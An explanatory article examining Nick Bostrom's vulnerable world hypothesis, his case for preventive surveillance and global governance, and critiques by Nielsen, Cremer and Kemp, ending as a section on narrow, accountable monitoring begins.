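# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis and Permanent Preventive Surveillance

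## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are today. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave the claim its name and standard wording in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). Others had voiced the worry before him, but the scientist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knew of no earlier in-depth analysis.

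The claim matters politically because of its "unless" clause. If some future technology lets a few people devastate civilization, governments may have to choose between accepting that outcome and watching everyone closely enough to prevent it. Whether they would face that choice, and how long the surveillance would have to last, depends on the details of the hypothesis.

### The urn of inventions

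Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to particularly careful or wise technology policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they have no way to un-invent something.

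Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include ideologies, institutional designs and organizational techniques as well as machines. The closest historical cases to a black ball are inventions that ruined people other than the inventors. For example, the European inventions behind ocean travel and overseas conquest had a somewhat similar effect on the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia.

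Bostrom admits that the plain urn is too simple. The colour of every ball is a complete surprise, whereas real researchers often have some idea where their work may lead. He therefore suggests giving the balls different textures that offer clues to their colour, and tying some together with string so that pulling out one drags others along. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in at once. The crowd matters most for what follows, because one researcher who leaves a ball alone achieves little if hundreds of others are reaching for it.

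### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining a different history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read this in a newspaper, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. Both reactors and bombs rely on this principle. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment supposes instead that someone could make a bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

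Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret, but other physicists will sooner or later have the same idea. He could ask them to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he gives the reason, and giving it would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. As physics advances, an insight that once took a genius comes within reach of any inventive student.

Suppose Szilard then persuades Albert Einstein, and the two alert President Franklin D. Roosevelt, as they did in fact. The real American government responded by building the bomb, but in the counterfactual it tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. It cannot explain the ban publicly without giving the secret away, so the ban is hard to defend politically and in court. Even if the ban survives, the physicists who lose their posts speculate about the reason. Some guess correctly, and a few of them tell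 colleagues in order to impress them, or publish because they think the ban is wrong. Laboratory staff let things slip, spies carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries discover it on their own. Bostrom's general point is that when many people can each release a secret independently, the chance that somebody does so approaches certainty as their number grows, even if releasing it is very unwise.

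The government could also try to take away the ingredients, though metal is too basic to civilization to remove. Officials could ban glass production and confiscate windowpanes, batteries and magnets, but pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their supplies. Such measures would probably gain political support only after nuclear explosions in a few cities.

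Bostrom gives the story two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and the curious destroy many cities, people abandon others, and the survivors live without electricity or glass. The authorities punish possession of forbidden materials with penalties as harsh as execution on the spot, and enforce the ban through paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic ending, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb. Even then the danger can return, because the survivors pass on what they know or their descendants rediscover it once they take up nuclear physics again.

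The story doesn't show that any such shortcut exists, but it illustrates how much depended on a fact of physics that nobody chose. By Bostrom's count, only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and no non-state group was known to have ever had one. Treaties helped, but there was a scarce material for them to control. Nielsen's calculation suggests that the price of energy was not the obstacle. At about five cents per kilowatt hour, the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 as electricity, while the B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars.

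### The formal statement

Bostrom's precise version is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He gives no date. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

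- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
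- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree and applies the concept to individuals as well. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. Societies can tolerate that failure as long as one murderer can kill only a limited number of people.

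Nielsen remarks that the definition describes a type of civilization mostly by what it lacks. Under this wording, a world could leave the default condition in several ways, for example if it had perfect policing or if nobody had destructive motives. The hypothesis alone therefore does not single out surveillance as the remedy, and Bostrom needs further argument to reach that conclusion.

Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of humanity is well over a billion people. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy mostly recovered within a few years.

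Losses on this scale fall far short of extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people without causing civilization there to collapse. The world could therefore recover from an event that passes Bostrom's threshold.

Bostrom deliberately defines the hypothesis to include catastrophes short of extinction. He sketches a stricter version, in which the default result is extinction or severe, permanent damage to humanity's prospects, but does not use it. He is asking whether the consequences of staying in the default condition are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and he thinks a lesser catastrophe is bad enough. Even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else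 could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. People who value living in a sovereign state might likewise prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

The lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also makes it less clear that the harm is worse than the remedy. A civilization can recover from losing 15 per cent of its people. If it builds a surveillance system to prevent that loss and then cannot dismantle the system, the surveillance may outlast the damage that one such disaster would have done. But if the danger remains, it could cause such disasters repeatedly.

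### An open question

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter retelling for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. Someone who thinks the hypothesis has a 30 per cent chance of being true and someone who thinks it has a 90 per cent chance can both accept this position. They may still disagree about policy, because Bostrom treats the strength of the reason the hypothesis gives for surveillance and global governance as roughly proportional to its probability.

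Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen deliberately made this a rough converse of Bostrom's claim rather than its strict negation, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two.

Nielsen also warns against two easy reasons for favouring the friendly end. One is that a cheap route to mass destruction sounds absurd. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, although he had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. The other is that if such a route existed, the destruction would already have happened by chance and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen thinks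 this argument has some force, but random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a researcher who understands the material can search deliberately.

His example is an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would know nothing of fire and have no reason to fear it. Once their chemistry was advanced enough, somebody could start a fire in which the magnesium burned in the carbon dioxide and the flames spread across the sands. The example suggests that ignorance of a danger is weak evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think that Earth has a similar danger.

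### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the destruction comes about. In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The main example is easy nukes. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, the world would count as vulnerable, because one successful team could cause the devastation.

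An attack becomes likely when enough people are capable of one, even if each is very unlikely to attack. If *N* people have the means and each has an independent probability *p* of using them, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, the chance of at least one attack is about 63 per cent for a million capable people and nearly 100 per cent for ten million. Bostrom thinks it plausible that no threat could deter more than one person in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data for the figure. In the "easy nukes" scenario, none of these people could devastate civilization alone, but hundreds could by each destroying a city, without needing to coordinate. Assuming independence is a simplification that probably understates the danger, since a first attack would give other people the idea.

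Type-2a covers technologies that give powerful actors both the ability to cause devastation and an incentive to use it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". The United States and the Soviet Union once held about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, but from the mid-1960s each had weapons, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack and strike back. If new technology had instead made the submarines easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have suffered relatively little damage. Each side would have known that the other could gain this advantage, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither wanted.

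In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. The example is "worse global warming", a world in which the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Drivers and electricity users would together cause the disaster, although none of them could do noticeable harm alone.

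In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a self-catalyzing process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed this possibility consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake. American scientists made such a mistake before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, when they assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. They expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck of this sort, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. If rivalry pushes actors into running a risk they know about, he classes the case as Type-2a.

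These differences determine who would need to be watched. In safe first strike, the dangerous actors are governments, and knowing everything about their citizens would not restrain them. Bostrom thinks that stronger domestic control may even have made past wars worse, since modern states used it to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. In worse global warming, dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so authorities can penalize polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who go unpunished. In surprising strangelets, the experimenters do not know about the risk, so they are not hiding it, and watching them would not reveal it.

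The "easy nukes" scenario is harder to police because the ingredients are everywhere, so anyone could be the attacker. Punishment after an attack would not save the city, and the threat of it does not deter people who accept their own death. Where one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, policing would fail if even one person evaded it. The authorities would have to notice the preparations and step in before the act, which is what Bostrom means by preventive policing. Since they cannot tell in advance who belongs to the apocalyptic residual, they would have to watch everybody. He describes one way they might do this, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks. He also allows for milder cases. If a dangerous technique at first requires special equipment and training, closer screening of workers in a certain kind of laboratory could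 reduce the risk for a few years, until the technique becomes easy enough for others.

### Stabilizing a vulnerability and closing it

A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous capability. Bostrom distinguishes between stabilizing a vulnerability and closing it. The world stabilizes a vulnerability by leaving the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that keeps the danger from leading to catastrophe. In easy nukes, for instance, police might intercept every would-be bomber while the method and materials remained unchanged. The vulnerability closes only when the danger itself ends, because protection has become affordable or people have lost the capability to cause the destruction.

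Stabilization therefore has to be maintained continuously. If the police in that world stood down after fifty quiet years, the danger would be as great as on the first day. The quiet years would not show that the danger had passed, since successful policing would also keep things quiet. Bostrom calls a world permanently vulnerable if no protective technology is possible and technology does not regress. Such a world would need stabilization indefinitely.

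### Security first, reflection afterwards

The length of this upkeep matters more because some philosophers hope to make use of the protected time. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who both study how present choices affect the very long-term future, put safety early in their plans for humanity.

Existential security is Ord's term for a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what is existential security*, quotes his figures on long-term risk. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last about 100 more centuries on average, while if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

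Lock-in occurs when a set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that, apart from reducing existential risk, people can substantially influence the long-term future through what becomes locked in. If lock-in is going to happen anyway, MacAskill prefers open-minded values to narrow ones, but he says that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still (quoted in the blog post *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

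The long reflection is a proposed long period of safety in which humanity works out what it ought to value before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the aim is a society that uses reason, empathy and debate to guide its values before any drastic action can lock them in.

Ord puts security first, the long reflection second and the fulfilment of humanity's potential last. This order makes sense because a civilization that has destroyed itself cannot reflect. But security has to hold for as long as the reflection lasts. If Type-1 vulnerabilities are real and humanity can only stabilize them, the monitoring that begins in the first phase must continue through the second, and people will be under surveillance while they think about values. A few years of this might be tolerable for the sake of survival. If it lasted for centuries, everyone taking part in the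 reflection would eventually be someone who had grown up under surveillance, including those who had to decide whether to end it.

In *The precipice* (2020), Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact but locked into a terrible form, as a catastrophe alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A surveillance system might protect humanity's potential in its early years but later destroy it by creating such a dystopia, if a faction captured the system and nobody could end it. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry mentions a related objection, that it may make no sense to divide humanity's long-term strategy into two distinct stages and give one precedence. If that is right, anyone proposing a security measure has to ask from the outset whether later generations could still undo it.

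## The case for near-total surveillance and strong global governance

Bostrom gets from the hypothesis to surveillance by elimination. He lists four changes that could in principle stabilize a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the usual wide range of human motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
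4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom lists four possible ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, preventive policing, and global governance. He finds the first two too weak, which leaves policing and governance. The list follows from the hypothesis, which predicts devastation if technological development continues while the three features of the default condition persist. Each option removes one of those four conditions. The list omits defensive technology because an affordable defence closes a vulnerability, and the list concerns vulnerabilities that are still open.

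### Stopping technology

Bostrom considers a general halt to technological development hopeless. He uses "technology" so broadly that stopping it would mean ending almost all inventive activity worldwide. He also thinks that even a successful halt would be unacceptable, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom supports limited restraint. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could use less energy and a smaller industrial plant. He advises researchers not to pursue it, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for an easier route to a bomb. More generally, he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can delay the danger, but it does not remove it if protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

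In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp dispute both of Bostrom's reasons for ruling out a halt to technological development. They worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, and their paper criticizes their own field. On the harm a halt would do, they point out that Bostrom counts a failure to reach technological maturity, the state in which a civilization has nearly all feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, people who lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Anyone who rejects the definition has less reason to rule out stopping.

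They cite weather modification as evidence that restraint is feasible. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification seems to have curtailed further research. The case suggests that states can agree to leave a military technology alone, but it is weaker evidence that they could contain a technique students could discover by themselves.

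Cremer and Kemp also make the disagreement look wider than it is. They write that Bostrom considers it "hardly realistic" to discontinue certain technologies, but in the 2019 paper he uses that phrase only about a complete halt to technological development. The two sides still disagree about how much targeted bans could cover. A ban has to specify its target, and Bostrom also wants protection against a black ball from a field nobody had thought to ban.

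### Changing motives

The second option is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, where destruction becomes easy for individuals, by only about 5 or 10 per cent. He does not show the calculation, but his assumptions are enough to reconstruct it.

Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Bostrom suggests treating the number as roughly uniform on a logarithmic scale. In other words, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Let *n* be the number of attackers needed, spread in this way over *k* orders of magnitude, and let *R* be the number of people who would attack. Devastation follows if *R* is at least *n*, so its probability is

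P = log₁₀(*R*) / *k*, for *R* between 1 and 10^*k*.

Halving *R* subtracts log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, from the numerator, so the probability falls by 0.30/*k*. That is 5 percentage points if *k* is 6 and 10 if *k* is 3. If the residual was large enough to make devastation certain at the start, the proportional reduction is also 0.30/*k*. Otherwise it is 0.30/log₁₀(*R*), or roughly 8 per cent for a residual of 8,000 people (about one in a million), whatever the value of *k*. Halving the risk would require reducing the residual to its square root, from 8,000 people to about 90.

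In a more concrete version, Bostrom supposes that a new technology lets an average individual kill at least a million people. He considers it about equally likely that the true figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people. If each attacker killed different people, reaching it would take about 1,200 attackers in the mildest case, then 120, 12, two and one in the others. A residual of 8,000, or even 4,000, is more than enough in all five cases. An intervention would have to remove about 85 per cent of the 8,000 to prevent devastation even in the mildest case.

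The weak point is the assumed distribution, which reflects ignorance and isn't based on data. If we had reason to think the number of attackers needed was close to the number who exist, even a modest reduction in their number could matter a great deal. Bostrom also allows for indirect benefits, since a slightly kinder population might cooperate better and so support stronger institutions.

Under Bostrom's assumptions, police who intercepted half of all attackers would reduce the risk by only a few per cent, just as halving the residual would. This is why he asks for almost perfect policing.

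Motives matter more where only a few actors are dangerous. In a Type-2a vulnerability, where powerful actors have an incentive to attack, a change of attitude in two or three governments could be enough to prevent one. Bostrom says the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Bostrom is also pessimistic about Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which the damage comes from many people each doing a little harm. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that an *X* below 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity, which seems consistent with how little most people give to global charity. Even a large increase in altruism that raised the saving needed to tempt them from 1 to 2 per cent would save civilization only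 if *X* fell between those two figures.

### Narrower countermeasures

Bostrom next considers keeping dangerous information secret, restricting materials, deterring attackers and taking more care over risky research. He thinks each of these less sweeping measures would help in some cases and fail in others.

Secrecy has the longest track record. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produced it. Scientists have rarely censored themselves, and Bostrom judges their attempts half-hearted and ineffective, though he notes that successes might not appear in the public record. Researchers' open debate over whether to publish certain work on avian flu may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

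The "easy nukes" scenario illustrates where secrecy, restrictions on materials and deterrence fail. One laboratory's caution achieves little if less careful laboratories later do the same research. Risk assessment reduces danger only if somebody acts on the findings, and it can produce dangerous information.

Bostrom concludes that none of these is a general solution. This depends heavily on the word "general", because he wants protection against every kind of black ball, including kinds nobody has imagined. He shows that a combination of partial measures would leave gaps, but not that it would fail to cover the dangers that are actually likely, which it might. Whether the gaps justify universal surveillance depends on how likely it is that someone will invent a black ball the partial measures do not cover.

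### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom uses the "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what fully developed preventive policing might involve. The name recalls the panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century plan for a prison in which a hidden guard could watch any inmate at any moment.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed around the clock.

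There, a "freedom officer" watches the video on several screens and listens through headphones. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Most cases would end at that point. If the wearer continues a forbidden activity after repeated warnings, the police may arrest them. People may take the tag off only in places that have other adequate sensors, as most buildings and vehicles do.

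The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom also sketches a version that relies less on officials. It sends an anonymized feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full recording only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

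Encryption would offer little protection, because the cameras would see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that a government could use such a system for other purposes.

Bostrom calls the details illustrative and also describes narrower versions. A government could require tags only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". It could also use preventive detention, for example by imprisoning anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after the loss of a few great cities. He uses this prediction to show how a frightened society might behave, and universal monitoring could look like the milder choice in such a society.

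Bostrom considers it plausible that states could already stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range by making full use of existing technology. He adds that success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from innocent activity. Detection and false-alarm rates therefore matter as much as the number of cameras.

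### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the price of continuous monitoring fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He presents the $140 as a condition and does not estimate what the system would cost today. He also does not say how he measures world GDP, which affects whether the claim is true.

A charge of $140 is less than 1 per cent of output only if output per head exceeds $14,000. In 2019, world output per head was below that level at market exchange rates but above it at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

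| Measure | World output per head, 2019 | $140 as a share | World output per head, 2025 | $140 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | about $11,400 | 1.2% | about $14,300 | 1.0% |
| Purchasing-power parity | about $18,000 | 0.8% | about $26,000 | 0.5% |

The claim was therefore correct in 2019 at purchasing-power parity and slightly wrong at market rates. By 2025, $140 had fallen to about 1 per cent of output even at market rates, but much of that fall comes from inflation. American prices rose by roughly a quarter over those years, so equipment and labour worth $140 in 2019 would cost about $175 in 2025, which is again about 1.2 per cent of output at market rates.

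Market exchange rates are the better measure for chips and cameras, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is better for officers, who earn local wages. By either measure the bill is large, at somewhat over a trillion dollars a year, but the world as a whole could afford it. Poor countries would find it much harder to pay. In a country with an output of $1,000 per head, a bill of $140 per head would take 14 per cent of output, so a worldwide system would need large transfers from richer states.

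The budget also depends on machines doing nearly all the watching. Staffing one post around the clock takes a little over four full-time workers. If each cost $14,000 a year, one post for every thousand wearers would cost about $59 per wearer, or two-fifths of the budget, and provide less than a minute and a half of human attention per wearer per day.

Bostrom argues that at $140 the system would plausibly save money even without preventing any catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figures for these savings, and this part of his calculation counts only money, not the loss of privacy or the risk of tyranny.

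### Enforcement between states

Policing inside each country would not be enough for a Type-2a vulnerability, in which the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom looks to a global authority that could forbid states to use the technology destructively. In the "safe first strike" scenario, this authority could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary to stop anyone from rebuilding them. Alternatively, it could keep its own arsenal as protection against a state that broke the agreement.

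Type-1 vulnerabilities can also require enforcement between states. Bostrom's example is a biological technique with which one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. A country without adequate monitoring would endanger every other country, because an attacker could work there and the disease would cross borders. Bostrom concludes that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls, including a well-governed state that refuses them because it values personal freedom or has a constitutional right to privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven, but says the danger to others would be far greater.

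This conclusion follows only for a danger of that size. If each attacker could destroy one city, a gap in one small country might allow the destruction of several cities but not the devastation of civilization. Even for the pandemic, Bostrom does not explain how the rest of the world would force a large, nuclear-armed state to comply. Trying to do so could start the kind of war that global governance is supposed to prevent.

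The global governance Bostrom calls for is narrower than "world government" might suggest. The authority would need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and manage the worst shared dangers. It would not need to settle trade disputes or make states cooperate on most other matters.

He also does not require the authority to be democratic. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower could in theory fill this role if it became dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He says explicitly that the authority need not be able to stabilize the world by fully legitimate means alone. Anyone who wants legitimacy for other reasons would have to argue for it separately.

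Cremer and Kemp connect this with a 2002 paper in which Bostrom considered technologies such as tiny robots that could destroy the biosphere. He argued that if a country decided to develop such a technology outside international control, other states should treat the decision itself as aggression, which could justify violating the country's sovereignty before it attacked anyone.

Bostrom thinks that with both policing and governance in place, the world could stabilize most vulnerabilities and safely continue scientific research. In a note, he concedes that either remedy could instead increase the total danger. For instance, leaders with great surveillance powers might be more inclined to make foolish decisions about risky technologies.

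### Building the system in advance

Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system, because by then it may be too late. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper and, a week later, a blogger explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have only hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, in addition to the time needed to win political support.

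International agreement could take even longer. States must recognize the need, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and one country may withdraw while another is still deciding whether to join. Bostrom's main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the risk by giving up most of their weapons. After decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament, while the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. He mentions the Montreal Protocol, which successfully dealt with ozone depletion, as a counterexample.

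As a compromise, Bostrom proposes developing the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance but leaving most of it unused. A world that could switch on extremely effective policing at short notice would already lack one feature of the semi-anarchic default condition, the limited capacity for preventive policing.

Keeping surveillance on standby has two difficulties, and the first is practical. People would already need to have the tags, and staff would need training, so most of the expense would come before any emergency. Even then, the software might not recognize preparations for a kind of attack discovered only the day before.

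The second difficulty is political, and Bostrom raises it himself. He quotes a 2013 warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and would give great power to anyone who later wanted to abuse it. Bostrom accepts that building "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to abuse the system. He suggests reducing that risk through structured transparency, a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each sees only what it needs.

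Bostrom also argues that building the system might lower the risk of tyranny. If a frightened government would otherwise create a worse system during a crisis, a careful project begun in calm times could take its place. The Patriot Act offers some support for the idea that crises produce hasty surveillance laws. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States adopted it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that its provisions broadly underpin the country's present surveillance network.

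The claim depends on three probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the calm project leads to tyranny, *q* the chance that a crisis would otherwise produce a rushed project, and *b* the chance that the rushed project leads to tyranny. Beginning early lowers the overall risk only if *a* is less than *q* × *b*. If a crisis project had a 20 per cent chance of happening and a 50 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, the calm project's risk would have to stay below 10 per cent over its entire existence. The comparison also assumes that a frightened government would be satisfied with the early system, when it might instead keep the surveillance but remove the safeguards.

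Bostrom does not estimate any of these quantities and says only that an early project "might" reduce the risk of totalitarianism. He adds that some increase in that risk could be worth accepting in return for protection against Type-1 threats. His case for early action therefore does not depend on reducing the risk of totalitarianism, but acting early has a greater downside if it does not reduce that risk.

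### How strong a claim Bostrom makes

Critics and defenders disagree over whether Bostrom recommends these measures. Cremer and Kemp write that he "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems" and call such measures his "preferred solution". His defenders reply that he is exploring what would follow if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true, and that he leaves open whether it is.

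Bostrom says his argument provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. He says he has not settled whether these changes would be desirable overall. He discusses the drawbacks only briefly, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. Among them are that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a captured world government could permanently block political progress.

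Cremer and Kemp anticipate the defence that Bostrom is only speculating. They answer that he published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the front, and promoted his ideas through a TED talk with over 2.5 million views, a popular podcast and a magazine article. The magazine article ends with advice for readers who can influence policing or global governance: fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilize civilization. Cremer and Kemp fear that aspiring autocrats could use such advice to justify subverting democratic institutions, whatever the intent behind it.

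The text partly supports both sides. Bostrom states without reservation in the policy box that a general capacity to deal with easily used black balls would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the technology exists. But this describes what complete protection would require, and a person can accept it while deciding that complete protection isn't worth the drawbacks. Calling surveillance his "preferred solution" is therefore inaccurate, because he never concludes, after weighing the benefits against the drawbacks, that surveillance is the best option.

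On Bostrom's view, the reason to strengthen these capacities scales with the probability of the hypothesis. He does not treat that probability as negligible, so the reason already has some weight, and the defenders go too far if they say that nothing follows unless the hypothesis turns out to be true. He says we should evaluate policies to strengthen these capacities more favourably than we otherwise would, and his timing argument applies before any particular danger is visible. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, comes closer to his position by summarizing it as the view that, to the extent the hypothesis is true, we should consider worldwide surveillance.

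On a straightforward comparison of expected harms, a system of surveillance and global governance is worth building if *p* × *s* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the world is vulnerable, *s* is the share of the danger that the system would remove, *D* is the harm of devastation, and *C* is the full downside of the system, including the risk of tyranny. Bostrom argues that *p* × *s* × *D* is large enough to deserve attention. He does not estimate *C*, and he says he will barely discuss the potential downsides, partly because they are already well known. Leaving that to others is reasonable in a philosophical paper, but a policymaker would also need an estimate of *C*.

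Bostrom's practical suggestions are more modest than the Panopticon. He writes that a sensible way to start protecting civilization from black balls might be to adopt partial measures in the fields where they seem most likely to appear. In biotechnology, these include tracking important materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and requiring suppliers to know their customers. Such measures would not require anyone to wear a camera at home, but Bostrom warns that the protection would cover only some scenarios and might be temporary.

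## The case for narrow and accountable monitoring

Some researchers accept that new technologies may call for more monitoring but doubt that anyone has to watch everything. They want systems that search for particular dangerous acts, reveal only those acts, and follow rules that outsiders can check. If such systems worked, a society could get much of the protection of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon without collecting recordings of everyone's life.

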